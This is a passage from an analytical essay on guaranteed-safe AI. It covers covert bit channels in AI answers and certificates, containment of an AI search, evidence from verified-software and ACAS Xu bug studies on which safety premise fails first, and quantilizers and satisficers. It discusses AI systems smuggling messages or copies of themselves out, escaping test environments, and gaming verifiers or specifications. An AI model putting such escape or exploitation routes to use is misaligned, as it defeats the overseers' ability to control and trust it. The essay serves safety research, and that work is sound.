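A sound world model covers what happens when the policy runs on the grid. It usually doesn't cover what happens when an engineer opens the file or developers use it to train another AI system. A message in the file could therefore cause harm even if every claim in the certificate is true.

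Nora Ammann, like Dalrymple, would require a proof that the answer is unique. The AI system can still choose between giving the answer and declining, which carries at most one bit. This limit needs some supporting rules:

- If the system can answer in any of 60 different minutes, or decline, it has 61 possible signals, which is almost six bits. Operators would have to release answers at a fixed time.
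- One answer can have many different proofs, so the certificate could carry a message too. Operators who store certificates for later rechecking would have to make sure that only checkers read them.
- The limit applies to each request, so a thousand requests could carry a thousand bits.

The larger drawback is reduced usefulness. A list of numbers has exactly one sorted version, but infinitely many programs sort lists correctly, and a policy is more like a program than a list. Engineers can make an answer unique by asking for the safe plan that uses the fewest resources and adding a rule for ties. Someone then has to prove that no other safe plan uses fewer, which is usually much harder than proving that one plan is safe. Asking for any safe plan within a resource limit is easier to satisfy, but it leaves the choice, and any message in it, to the AI system.

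One critic asked how much economically valuable work would qualify if developers limited such systems to tasks with provably unique answers. For whole policies, probably very little would qualify. Where necessary, Ammann, like Dalrymple, would accept a cap on the number of bits instead.

### Containing the search

Dalrymple takes a broader approach in *A list of core AI safety problems*. He would limit and penalize the complexity of the plans that people take out of the system, so that no plan can hold enough information to encode a superintelligence.

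The limit works well against the threat he describes, an AI system smuggling out a copy of itself. A model with 100 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 200 gigabytes, so it couldn't fit in a policy file limited to one megabyte. The limit does much less to stop the system from influencing people, because a persuasive 500-character note to an engineer would take up only 0.05% of that file. A limit low enough to exclude the note would probably exclude every useful neural network as well.

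The system might also escape without using its answer. OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026, so the assumption that containment holds needs its own evidence. Dalrymple wants developers to formally verify the computing environment before they train any model large enough to cause a serious accident, and to verify the proof checkers inside it. He would also make every computation deterministic, so that nothing outside the system can influence it through an unplanned channel. Determinism would also help with the order of arithmetic operations. He would strictly control physical access and have the machines erase their contents if anyone broke in.

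Dalrymple considers these measures roughly sufficient. He expects the software to take a lot of work but add little to running costs, and he cites HACMS as evidence that secure isolation is possible. Unlike a uniqueness proof, a verified environment doesn't restrict which tasks the AI system can do. But an AI data centre is a much larger system than the software HACMS protected, and it contains many graphics processors and network cards that write directly to memory. Under seL4's assumptions, engineers would have to verify the software that controls those devices before the kernel's proof applied to the machines running the search.

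## Which assumption fails first in realistic systems

Developers can't give all four premises the same attention, so it helps to know which one is likely to fail first. Here, the premise that fails first is the one whose failure is most likely to let an unsafe policy through as the search gets stronger. This isn't necessarily the premise with the most known errors or the one that takes the most work to satisfy.

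Suppose an error in the grid model makes 1 in 1,000 accepted controllers unsafe but has no effect on their scores. A gap in the specification makes only 1 in 100,000 unsafe, but those controllers outscore all the others. If the operator picks the highest-scoring of ten controllers, the chance that it is unsafe is about 0.1% from the model error and about 0.01% from the specification gap. If she picks from 10,000, the risk from the model error stays near 0.1%, while the risk from the specification gap rises to 9.5%. The specification gap becomes the larger risk at about 100 controllers.

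Nobody has figures like these for a real system. The best evidence comes from projects where people finished a proof and others later looked for what it had missed. Almost all of it concerns software and controllers that nobody had optimized against the proof, so it tells us more about where the weak points are than about how quickly a search would find them.

### Failures that block a proof and failures that pass one

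Each premise can go wrong in two directions.

| Premise | Failure that blocks a proof | Failure that passes an unsafe policy |
|---|---|---|
| World model | It allows far more than reality can do, so the risk bound is too high | It omits something that really happens |
| Specification | It forbids harmless things that every useful policy does | It permits something unacceptable |
| Verifier | It runs out of time or rejects a true claim | It accepts a false claim |
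| Running system | Engineers can't show that it matches the verified policy | It differs from the verified policy and nobody notices |

Dalrymple predicted that his Open Agency Architecture would fail as a flop rather than a catastrophe, which fits the middle column. The clearest case he describes, in the comments on *A list of core AI safety problems*, is a bound that is sound but too loose to justify confidence in a policy. The policy is then never released from containment, which makes the outcome "a flop rather than a foom" ("foom" means a sudden, runaway growth in AI capabilities).

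In the right-hand column, by contrast, the developer gets an accepted policy and a certificate that passes every check, just as she would if all four premises held. The wording of the plan's hypotheses hides this difference. The hypotheses are that people *can* train a sufficiently accurate model that they understand, and *can* find features that make them reasonably confident of humanity's survival. If people can't, they may well notice, because they will have no usable model or no confidence. But they may also wrongly believe they have succeeded. For example, a team could understand every line of its model and feel confident about its list of forbidden outcomes even though both leave out the same effect.

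Policies that fail verification also have to stay blocked. A team whose policies keep failing can narrow the model, drop a requirement or skip the slowest proofs. Any of these changes can let through a policy that would have failed, and two of the software projects below did this by accident.

### Verified software

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three programs that keep copies of data on several servers. The protocols that keep such copies consistent when machines crash or messages go missing are notoriously hard to implement. All three programs came with machine-checked proofs. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for errors and found 16.

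| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before the new one was safely on disk |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's didn't require each request to take effect only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

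Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code could make a server crash or hang, and five could produce incorrect results. Most arose because the verified part relied on a false assumption about its surroundings. Chapar's proof, for instance, assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated message could overwrite a newer value with an older one. In the theorem's terms, the model omitted something that happens in the real system. A few bugs fit the fourth premise better. For example, one verified function in Verdi was mathematically correct but ran out of stack memory when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

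The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is impressive, since Fonseca and colleagues found 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. They warn against comparing the totals directly because the systems and the bug-finding methods were very different. They also didn't search for bugs in the operating system, the core of the verifier or the hardware, so the study doesn't measure how often those parts fail.

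Their explanation for the result is that an error in verified code survives only if a second error, in the specification or the verifier, matches it. A match is unlikely when honest programmers make mistakes at random. But a search can look for programs that match a given omission, so it doesn't depend on chance.

IronFleet's specification gives a rough idea of how hard this is. The real server checked for duplicate requests, although the specification didn't require it to. The researchers disabled the check by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. They then wrote a tool that made random changes to functions they had chosen. Disabling the check in a way that still passed took an average of 18 attempts for one function, 377 for another and 8,015 for a third. The search could have taken much longer if they hadn't chosen the functions, but a few thousand attempts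 is very few for an automated search. Checking for duplicates also takes time, so a search for the fastest verified server would favor removing the check.

IronFleet's developers didn't regard the omission as a bug. The specification was meant to guarantee linearizability, which, as they understood the term, doesn't require handling each request only once. So two groups of experts could read the same short formal specification and disagree about what linearizability requires.

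Two bugs in IronFleet's tools together caused its build tool to accept every program, including programs that asserted a plain falsehood. The download combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed on startup, and no program should have passed verification. But the build tool read only the first message it received, which reported no errors, and never reached the message reporting the crash.

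Running out of memory could cause the same false acceptance. An AI system rewarded for accepted programs might therefore learn to write programs that exhaust the prover's memory, without finding any flaw in the prover's logic. Fonseca and colleagues recommend treating anything other than a clean success as a rejection, and regularly giving the verifier incorrect programs to check that it rejects them. Their testing toolkit detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but they built it after finding those bugs, so it would probably catch a smaller share of new ones.

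### A later case from cryptography

Nearly a decade later, *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports a similar pattern in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from a company that specializes in verified code. Of 13 vulnerabilities that verification missed, nine were in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine caused decryption failures in the messaging service Signal.

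This preprint comes from a party to a bitter public dispute with the libraries' developers, but the developers' account of where errors occur is fairly similar. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes nine years with HACL\*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified source code. Bhargavan's team twice found errors in the specifications. More commonly, users found bugs in about 1,800 lines of unverified C code. He added that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code.

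Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, replied the same day with *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which reports two wrong specifications and one false lemma. One of the wrong specifications concerns a step that expands a compressed number. Expanding 0 should give 0, and the program does this, but for the shortest compressed numbers the specification gives 832.

A real attempt to prove the program correct would have failed, because the program and its specification disagreed, and the developers would have found the mistake. They didn't find it because the project's settings *admitted* the proof, meaning that the proof assistant accepted the claim without checking it. This contradicts Symbolic Software's argument that even completed proofs would only have shown the program correct against the wrong definition.

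The false lemma states that certain numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, always fit in a single bit. According to Symbolic Software, the build system skipped slow proofs by default, including this one, and no automated job ever ran the full check. The documentation nevertheless listed the file as fully verified. Bhargavan, by contrast, writes that the team accepts a change only after verifying all the code again. Whichever account is right about the project as a whole, a proof that takes too long to check would otherwise block the code, and skipping it by default lets the code through.

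The wrong specification would be more dangerous in guaranteed-safe AI. In libcrux, people had written the program separately from the specification, so a completed check would have exposed the disagreement. A search that builds a policy to satisfy a specification has no independently written program to check against it. The search would return a program that expands 0 to 832, and the proof would succeed. Ordinary tests with known answers would still catch this mistake, which is a good reason to keep running them on verified systems, but nobody has a list of known answers for a new way of running a power grid.

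Older projects had similar problems. *SoK* (2024), a study of security guarantees for software, describes two bugs in verified parts of the compiler CompCert. One was missed because the specification was incomplete, and the other because of an invalid axiom. The study also notes that Spectre, a processor flaw, leaks information in violation of a property researchers had proved about seL4 five years before the flaw's discovery.

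### When the verifier could fail first

In these projects, the logical core of the verifier was rarely the problem. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, explain why it usually isn't for software written by people. They cite an average of one critical bug a year in Rocq, then called Coq. They assume that CompCert's designers wouldn't exploit such a bug on purpose, and they consider it highly unlikely that the designers would trigger one by accident in a way that looked innocent to anyone reading the code and produced errors too rare for testing to find.

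The kernel bugs that AI-assisted searches found in 2026 suggest that that assumption doesn't hold for an AI system rewarded for every accepted proof. So which assumption fails first probably depends on what the search optimizes. If the search is for fast programs and people write the proofs honestly, a gap in the specification or in the model of the surroundings is likely to fail first. If the search is for proofs of claims that may be false, the verifier may fail first, because a false claim has no valid proof. This is an inference, because no study has compared the two kinds of search on the same system.

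Developers have better defences against verifier errors, such as second checkers and stored certificates, but these would not reveal that a specification leaves out duplicate requests.

### Collision avoidance between aircraft

ACAS Xu helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Its original design used a very large table of advice. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace an early version of the table, using about a thousandth of the storage. Once a second, one of the networks selects a gentle or sharp turn to the left or right, or indicates that there is no conflict.

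The networks became one of the most popular tests for neural network verifiers. Most of this work concerned single decisions. One property, for example, is that the network commands a turn if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Proving this for every possible input doesn't show whether the two aircraft will collide, because that also depends on how far an aircraft turns in a second and what the networks advise next.

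Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the whole loop of networks and moving aircraft. They assumed favorable conditions, with perfect sensors, immediate execution of every command, and another aircraft that flew straight at a constant speed. They defined a near collision as coming within 500 feet horizontally at the same altitude, then worked backwards from every kind of near collision to see whether any could follow from a start with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about 11.5 miles) apart.

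The search usually found a near collision in less than a minute. It ran on a simplified version of the system that rounds its inputs, but the near collisions also happened when Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks. In one, an aircraft was already moving out of the other's path when the system turned it back into that path.

Random testing would have found few of these cases. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch of 1.5 million random encounters produced about 17 near collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and were converging, the average was 0.07, so most batches would have found none. Bak and Tran's method found a near collision of this second type with the system's own aircraft flying at 964 feet per second. In 150 million simulated encounters of that type, no near collision involved a speed above 343 feet per second.

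The specification was incomplete. A rule about single decisions can allow a sequence of events that ends in a collision, even if the verifier makes no mistake. The proofs had no model of the moving aircraft, and without one nobody could state the requirement "the aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other". When Bak and Tran added a model and stated that requirement, the proof failed, so verification now caught a flaw it had previously missed.

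A safety proof did succeed for a narrower range of conditions, with the system's own aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. It covered 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes, but it applies only to the version that rounds its inputs. If an operator relied on this proof to install the original networks, the fourth premise would fail.

The world model could easily have failed too. The method proved the rounded system safe in about a minute when the two speeds were fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second. A developer whose world model allowed only those speeds would have had a valid proof of safety for networks that cause near collisions at other speeds.

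Bak and Tran's assumptions have the same effect. They ignore sensor errors and delays, which makes the near collisions they found more convincing, since the system failed even under ideal conditions. But these assumptions make their proof of safety less useful, because a real intruder may turn and a real aircraft may respond late. Their analysis also checks for collisions only once a second.

In physical control generally, the specification is likely to fail first if developers verify components separately. If they state the requirement for the whole system, the world model is probably the weakest premise. "No near collision" takes one line to write, but a sound model has to cover every sensor fault, delay and manoeuvre that matters. The same is probably true of a power grid, where "no large blackout" is fairly easy to define but the behaviour of old equipment in a rare storm is hard to model.

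This order is an inference from one early prototype. The designers also didn't search for networks that would pass the proofs, so the case doesn't show what optimization would do. If a search rewarded networks for giving as few turn commands as possible, it could favor ones that obey the rule about single decisions but turn too late.

### Systems that act on people and institutions

Suppose the grid operator also has an AI system that sends 50,000 messages a year to staff, suppliers and officials. The operator wants less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that any message leads someone to do serious harm.

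Suppose also that careful studies support a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the risk from each message, whatever came before it. Adding up the risks from 50,000 messages gives a yearly bound of 500%, which is useless. Assuming that the messages are independent only lowers the bound to 99.3%. To meet the yearly limit, each message would need a risk of at most 1 in 500 million. Confirming that with 95% confidence would take about 1.5 billion messages without serious harm, or 30,000 years of correspondence.

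Engineers avoid this problem in physical systems by finding regularities that hold whatever the controller does. A cable carrying a given current heats up the same way whether a simple program or a superhuman one chose the current. But people's responses depend on what someone says to them, and a stronger search will find things to say that nobody tried in the studies, so the evidence for the limit gets weaker as optimization increases.

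Averaging, which helps with the demand of a million households, doesn't solve the problem either. A single official may be able to approve an unsafe power station, and there is nothing to average that decision with.

The model's range of human responses therefore tends to grow so wide that no policy passes verification. So far, Dalrymple's "flop" describes the result. If the developer then forbids messages to people, she is back to a system for physical control. If she instead narrows the range without evidence, or leaves persuasion out of the specification, the system passes verification without being any safer.

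Writing the harm into the specification is difficult even with a perfect model. Suppose the operator wants to rule out the electricity regulator losing its independence. A formal rule might require the regulator to reject at least some of the operator's requests, or its staff to open every file. A regulator that relied completely on the AI system could satisfy both requirements by rejecting a few unimportant requests and opening files that contain only summaries written by the system.

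The important question is whether the regulator would have refused a dangerous request for its own reasons. The records can't show this if nobody made such a request that year. A specification could cover hypothetical requests, but the model would then have to predict how the officials would have reasoned, so safety would again depend on the model's accuracy.

People also disagree about which kinds of influence are acceptable. Ammann treats this as a separate research problem, because a specification involves choices about risk and competing preferences that the people affected should see as legitimate. One goal of her programme is to develop methods for different groups to deliberate over these choices. Such methods could make a specification fairer, but they wouldn't show that it was complete.

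Nobody has produced a complete specification for such systems, though none of this proves that one is impossible. There is also no verified system of this kind to examine for bugs. Most likely, the model first becomes vacuous and blocks everything, and an unsafe policy later gets through because someone relaxed the specification or the model to make the system usable.

### Hardest to build and likeliest to fail

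People who have worked on guaranteed-safe AI name different weak points, partly because they are answering different questions. Dalrymple calls the framework for combining world models the hard part, or at least the part he endorses focusing on first, which is a claim about research priorities. Without this framework, nobody will be able to build a large enough world model, and the plan will be blocked.

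Silent failures would matter more if a good framework were built, because AI systems could then write large models much faster than people now can, and each model might contain omissions that nobody has time to look for. So Dalrymple may be right about what is hardest to build, even if these omissions are more likely to let an unsafe policy through.

Critics have mostly worried about failures that would go undetected. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that developers can show that a model matches the world, and the commenter who raised memetic warfare doubts that they can specify damage to human judgment. The first objection seems to matter most for biology and physical control, and the second for systems that talk to people.

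Ammann's 2026 thesis is close to the critics on this point. She writes that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and she wants tools that help people audit these by bringing out edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. She also raises a practical form of the fourth premise. If a company gives a regulator a proof, the regulator needs a good reason to believe that the proof is about the system in question.

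The software evidence supports her emphasis, although the "surrounding assumptions" produced many more bugs than the specifications did. Fonseca and colleagues found 11 bugs in connecting code and two in specifications, and Kobeissi and Bhargavan each also report more errors in unverified code. Under stronger optimization, specifications could account for a larger share of failures, because tests can find many bugs in connecting code before a search exploits them, but a test written from an incomplete specification will have the same gap.

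The table applies this reasoning to each kind of system. The entries for "likely first failure" are inferences except in the first and third rows, which describe what researchers found.

| Type of system | Likely first failure | Detectable before deployment? | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified software written by people | Assumptions about the network, disk and other surroundings, followed by the specification | Often, by testing the unverified code and giving the verifier false claims | Moderate: several projects agree, but they are few and one is in dispute |
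| Verified software found by a strong AI search | The specification, or the verifier if the search gets credit for every accepted proof | Verifier bugs often, with independent checkers; gaps in the specification only if someone thinks to test for them | Weak: the bugs are real, but nobody has measured the order |
| Physical control with proofs about separate components | The specification | Yes, if engineers also analyse the whole system | Strong for one early aircraft prototype, limited beyond it |
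| Physical control with a requirement for the whole system | The world model | Partly: trials can expose common omissions but rarely the rare ones | Weak to moderate: the aircraft case and general engineering experience |
| Systems that act on people and institutions | The specification, or a model that someone narrowed after a sound one blocked every policy | A vacuous bound is obvious; an omitted harm usually isn't | Weak: argument only, with no verified system to study |

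## Whether settling for a good-enough policy helps

If all four premises hold for every accepted policy, settling for less than the best adds no safety and can reduce performance. A satisficer that takes any accepted drone policy scoring at least 10.4 per trip can score up to 0.52 less than the maximizer, and both stay within the permitted crash risk. So settling can help only as insurance against a premise failing. Its value depends on how many accepted policies the failure affects and how highly they score.

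Developers can settle for a good-enough policy in two ways. They can bound the target, so that searching further gains nothing beyond some point, or they can choose less selectively among the policies that pass.

### Bounding the target

Dalrymple and colleagues rule out specifications that contain an unbounded evaluation of the state of the world. "Supply as much clean water as possible" is unbounded, because a policy can always do better. But a policy can fully meet "supply everyone with 50 litres a day", and a stronger search can't improve on a policy that does.

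*A list of core AI safety problems* caps the score at a success probability such as 98%, and also bounds the performance metric, which rates each course of events. The metric has either a lowest and a highest value or only two values, such as "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe".

A comment on Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) shows why capping the expected score isn't enough. An agent that wants an expected total of nine paperclips would be content with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ of them, since the expected number is ten. If no outcome can count for more than nine paperclips, that gamble is nearly worthless. But limiting what each outcome can count for, without also capping the expected score, would bring back the incentive to gain power that the cap removes.

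The cap also makes the list's penalty for changing the course of the world much more effective. Suppose three grid controllers have these chances of keeping the power on, and the penalty is small:

| Controller | Chance of success | Penalty | Score without cap | Score capped at 98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses existing plants | 98% | 0.01 | 97.99 | 97.99 |
| Buys extra reserve plants | 99.5% | 0.10 | 99.40 | 97.90 |
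| Takes over neighbouring grids | 99.9% | 0.20 | 99.70 | 97.80 |

The most power-hungry controller scores highest without the cap. The cap gives all three controllers the same reward for success, so even a tiny penalty determines which one scores highest.

But the search still maximizes the capped score, including the penalty. If the penalty has a loophole, such as a missing variable for public alarm, the search now favors policies that exploit it. The developers could bound the penalty too, by treating all policies below some level of disruption as equally good, but then they would need another way to choose among the tied policies.

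Safe policies also have to be able to reach the cap. If the best safe controller succeeds 96% of the time, a search with a cap of 98% will still prefer a falsely accepted controller that does better. And when safe and falsely accepted policies both reach the cap, the search can't tell them apart. The list's shutdown timer helps somewhat, since gaining power is less attractive if it has to produce a benefit before the system shuts down.

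### What a quantilizer can guarantee

The second approach, the quantilizer, has a mathematical guarantee. Jessica Taylor developed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organization. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the reference distribution could be a set of actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. For the grid, it could be human engineers' designs that pass verification.

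Let D(π) be the probability of policy π in the reference distribution. The quantilizer ranks the policies by task score and keeps the top fraction q. The kept policies have a total probability of q, so it divides each probability by q to make them add up to 1. If a policy is on the boundary, only the part that fits counts. No policy's probability can therefore rise by more than a factor of 1/q, which Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states as a lemma:

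Q(π) ≤ D(π)/q,

where Q(π) is the probability that the quantilizer picks π.

Now let δ be the share of the reference distribution that is falsely accepted. Adding up the inequality over all falsely accepted policies gives

P(the chosen policy is unsafe) ≤ δ/q.

If δ is 1 in 10,000 and q is 1%, the risk is at most 1%, even if every falsely accepted policy outscores every safe one. Nobody needs to know which policies are falsely accepted. The same reasoning applies to expected harm. According to MIRI, drawing from the top 10% makes it at most 10 times as high as in the reference distribution, and drawing from the top 1% makes it at most 100 times as high.

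According to *explained simply quantilizers*, Taylor also proved that no other procedure does better when all we know about the harm is a limit on its expected size under the reference distribution. All the harm might come from whichever policy a procedure favours most. To guarantee that expected harm is at most 1/q times that limit, a procedure therefore can't make any policy more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the reference distribution. The highest average score under this constraint comes from giving each policy as much probability as allowed, starting from the top of the ranking, until none is left.

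Taking the best of 100 policies sampled from the reference distribution has the same 1% bound as drawing from the top 1%, so limiting the number of candidates is already a mild form of optimization.

How much performance is lost this way depends on how the scores are spread. The table is based on the assumptions that they follow a bell curve and that δ is 1 in 10,000.

| Fraction drawn from | Average score above a typical policy | Upper bound on risk |
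|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.01% |
| Top 10% | 1.8 standard deviations | 0.1% |
| Top 1% | 2.7 | 1% |
| Top 0.1% | 3.4 | 10% |
| Top 0.01% | 4.0 | 100% |

Each step down the table multiplies the risk bound by ten and adds less to the score than the step before. The best of a million policies would average about 4.9 standard deviations.

Suppose one standard deviation is worth £10m a year to the grid operator. Choosing from the top 1% instead of taking the best of a million then costs about £22m a year. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that 1 in 10,000 of the accepted controllers are unsafe and outscore all the others. The maximizer then has about a 5% chance of choosing an unsafe controller, and the quantilizer has about a 0.05% chance. Over one year, quantilizing is worth its cost if a disaster would cost more than about £440m, which a large blackout might.

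The quantilizer also needs weaker evidence, because the premises have to hold only for nearly all of an ordinary sample. In principle, engineers could draw 30,000 accepted controllers from the reference distribution and examine each one. If they found no false acceptances, they could be 95% confident that δ is below 1 in 10,000. In practice, they usually can't tell whether a controller was falsely accepted, especially if it causes a blackout only once in a thousand years.

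### The drone with a threshold

In the earlier drone example with the wrong model, route B yields 14 instead of 10, but its true crash risk is 10%, not the 3% in the model. The verifier accepts any policy that sends up to 23% of trips by route B, but a policy stays within the 1% limit only if it sends at most 6.25% that way.

Suppose a satisficer sets a pay threshold and then picks a share for route B uniformly at random from the accepted shares that meet the threshold.

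| Pay threshold | Shares of route B that qualify | Chance of picking a safe policy | Average true crash risk | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | 0–23% | 27% | 1.5% | 10.46 |
| 10.1 | 2.5–23% | 18% | 1.6% | 10.51 |
| 10.2 | 5–23% | 7% | 1.7% | 10.56 |
| 10.4 | 10–23% | 0% | 2.0% | 10.66 |
| Maximizer | 23% | 0% | 2.6% | 10.92 |

At a threshold of 10, the satisficer has a 27% chance of picking a safe policy, and its average crash risk is about 40% lower than the maximizer's. At 10.4, still below the maximum of 10.92, it is certain to pick an unsafe policy, because any reward above 10.25 requires breaking the limit. The developer would need to know about that 10.25 cutoff to choose a safer threshold.

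A quantilizer that treats all accepted shares as equally likely does no better. Since 73% of its reference distribution is unsafe, δ/q, the upper bound on its risk of picking an unsafe policy, is at least 73%. If it draws from the top 10%, the true risk is 100%.

Better reference data would help. Suppose human dispatchers mostly avoid route B because they have heard about the wind between the towers. Only 5% of them send more than 6.25% of trips that way, and those dispatchers' policies are also the best paid. A draw from the top half of policies, ranked by pay, is then unsafe 10% of the time, and a draw from the top 10% is unsafe half the time. Both risks are exactly δ/q, so nobody could prove a tighter bound without further information.

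### Which failures it protects against

Loose selection works best when a *world model* has a rare error that raises a controller's score. If only 1 in 10,000 accepted controllers runs two particular power lines at full load, and the model is wrong only in that state, a maximizer may well choose one of those controllers. A random draw from the top 1% of accepted controllers would choose one at most 1% of the time. But if the model leaves out ice storms and 60% of the accepted controllers can't cope with one, even a random choice from all of them is unsafe 60% of the time.

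The kind of satisficer matters when the gap is in the *specification*. A reference distribution based on human behaviour reflects some requirements that people forgot to write down. Carey explicitly assumes that the demonstrations show any required behaviour the designers leave out of the score. Few human engineers would design a controller that cuts off a hospital every night, so a quantilizer would rarely choose one, even without a rule about hospitals.

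A satisficer with only a threshold has no such protection. A large share of the controllers that pass may neglect something the specification omits. For example, if the specification covers only one year, most accepted controllers might skip maintenance that prevents failures in month 13. Human examples don't help either if people often cause the omitted harm. If engineers usually overwork their maintenance crews, a quantilizer probably will too.

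Settling for a lower task score helps very little against an unsound verifier, because finding any policy with an accepted certificate already takes a search, and that search can turn up false proofs. Suppose 1 in a million ordinary controllers meets a strict specification and has a valid proof, and an AI prover gets a false proof accepted for 1 in 10 million of the others. About 9% of the accepted controllers are then unsafe, even before anyone compares their scores. For a draw from the top 1%, the upper bound on the chance of getting an unsafe controller, δ/q, is about 900%, so it guarantees nothing.

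If the prover can prove False, it can get every controller accepted. A quantilizer based on human designs would still choose a fairly ordinary controller, but that protection would come from the human engineers and would disappear if the prover supplied the controllers.

Mismatches with the *running system* work much like errors in the world model. The networks that Murray edited so that rounding errors would break their certificates were very unusual, so a quantilizer that draws from normally trained networks would rarely choose one like them. But if a compiler bug disables the same safety check in every controller, choosing a different controller won't restore the check.

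Settling for a good-enough policy therefore helps most against failures that only a strong search would find. When many ordinary policies share a mistake, developers have to fix the premise.

### Where the reference distribution comes from

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The pick is very likely fine, whereas optimizing as hard as possible might mean choosing only among bad apples. But it also asks where "trusted" distributions come from and how anyone would estimate the expected error.

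Verification makes this harder. Suppose 1 in a million human-designed controllers is falsely accepted. If all the designs pass verification, δ is 1 in a million. If only 1% pass, δ among the accepted ones is 1 in 10,000, because the verifier has removed 99% of the designs but none of the falsely accepted ones. If no human design passes, perhaps because people rarely write controllers in a form that is easy to verify, the quantilizer has no accepted designs to sample from.

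Developers might then ask a powerful AI system to generate the candidates. *Embedded Agency* warns that a sufficiently rich search space is sure to contain elements that carry out adversarial strategies. The generator may also have done much of the optimizing already. If it keeps only the best 0.1% of its drafts and a quantilizer draws from the top 1% of those, the quantilizer is drawing from the top 0.001% of the original drafts. If δ is 1 in 10,000 among the original drafts, the bound is 1,000%, even though the developers may think they are optimizing only mildly.

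Treating every option as equally likely can still favor acquiring power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) covers quantilizers with a uniform reference distribution. For example, suppose a controller can reach nine out of ten possible outcomes only by acquiring extra power plants. If it chooses uniformly among the outcomes, it acquires the plants 90% of the time. A quantilizer that draws from the top-scoring fraction does so equally often, averaged over every way of assigning the scores to the ten outcomes.

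The reference distribution should also be over whole policies, not single commands. Suppose a dangerous plan takes six steps, and an ordinary operator would take each with probability 10%, independently of the others. The operator would then carry out the whole plan one time in a million. But if a controller draws each command separately from the top 10%, and each dangerous step ranks there, the controller may be certain to take all six. This helps explain why quantilizers do badly in repeated games, a weakness Taylor herself points out.

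Choosing a whole policy once avoids this problem, but choosing a new one every month brings back part of it. If each monthly draw carries a risk of up to 1%, the risk over a year is at most 12%. There are also far too many whole policies to list and rank, so a practical system has to work with samples.

### Satisficers that choose maximizers

Armstrong's post raises a different objection, which is that an easy way to reach a threshold is to create a maximizer. Let U be the score that both agents care about and E its expected value. He argues that

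E(U, if a maximizer of U exists) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer of U exists),

because a maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected score and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. A satisficer that can rewrite itself may therefore find it simpler to become a maximizer than to work out a complicated plan. Armstrong concludes that, unless we can reliably ban this strategy, we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

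A commenter gives an example in which a satisficer has to rewrite itself to meet its target. Sally wants an expected nine paperclips, and a game show tosses a coin. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, she is offered nine but can refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. If she turns herself into a maximizer before the toss, she will refuse the nine and take ten if she wins, so she expects exactly nine.

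Another commenter replies that Sally doesn't need to rewrite herself if she chooses a whole strategy before the toss. In guaranteed-safe AI, developers choose whole policies before deployment, so this problem shouldn't arise when they select one. But the policy they choose may itself be a maximizer. A grid controller could meet its cost threshold by running a powerful planner that searches for the cheapest command every five seconds. The proof covers whatever the planner does if the premises hold, but if one is false, the planner can exploit the error while it runs, even though the developers stopped searching once they found a good-enough controller.

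Armstrong's inequality doesn't show that a satisficer will do this. When several options meet the threshold, the definition of a satisficer doesn't determine which one it takes, as some commenters noticed. If safe controllers are easy to find and open-ended planners are rare, the first acceptable controller found will probably be safe. The objection is much stronger when the threshold is so high that little except a maximizer can reach it.

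MIRI replies that building a maximizer may be a good way to satisfice but not necessarily to quantilize. If 1 in a million reference controllers uses an open-ended planner to make its decisions, a random draw from the top 1% will select such a controller at most 1 time in 10,000. But such controllers may become common in the reference distribution as engineers start to use open-ended planners.

In *aspiration-based* designs, the agent instead tries to make the expected total of some quantity equal a chosen target, so exceeding the target is as much a failure as falling short. At each step, the agent calculates the highest and lowest expected totals it could still reach after each action. It picks one action that would leave it at or below the target and another that would leave it at or above, then chooses randomly between them, with probabilities that make the average equal the target. It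 then sets a target for the next step in the same way. If the world model is correct and the original target is achievable, the expected total equals the target exactly.

This answers part of Armstrong's objection, since a maximizer of the total would overshoot. Many policies usually meet such a target, while only one or a few achieve a maximum, so designers can also choose policies that vary less or change less of the world.

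If they don't use it, the result can be extreme. A drone that aims for average pay of exactly 10.2 could fly route B on 5% of trips, with a true crash risk of 0.88%. It could also choose once, at random, between always flying route A (78% chance) and always following the maximizer's policy (22% chance). The expected pay is still 10.2, but the drone now has a 22% chance of adopting a policy with a crash risk of 2.6%.

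An aspiration-based agent also relies on its world model, and a target of 10.4 would break the true limit even without the coin toss. The designs I have described so far use a decision procedure written by hand, so they exclude a single large neural network that learns to act from experience.

### Tests against imitation and optimization

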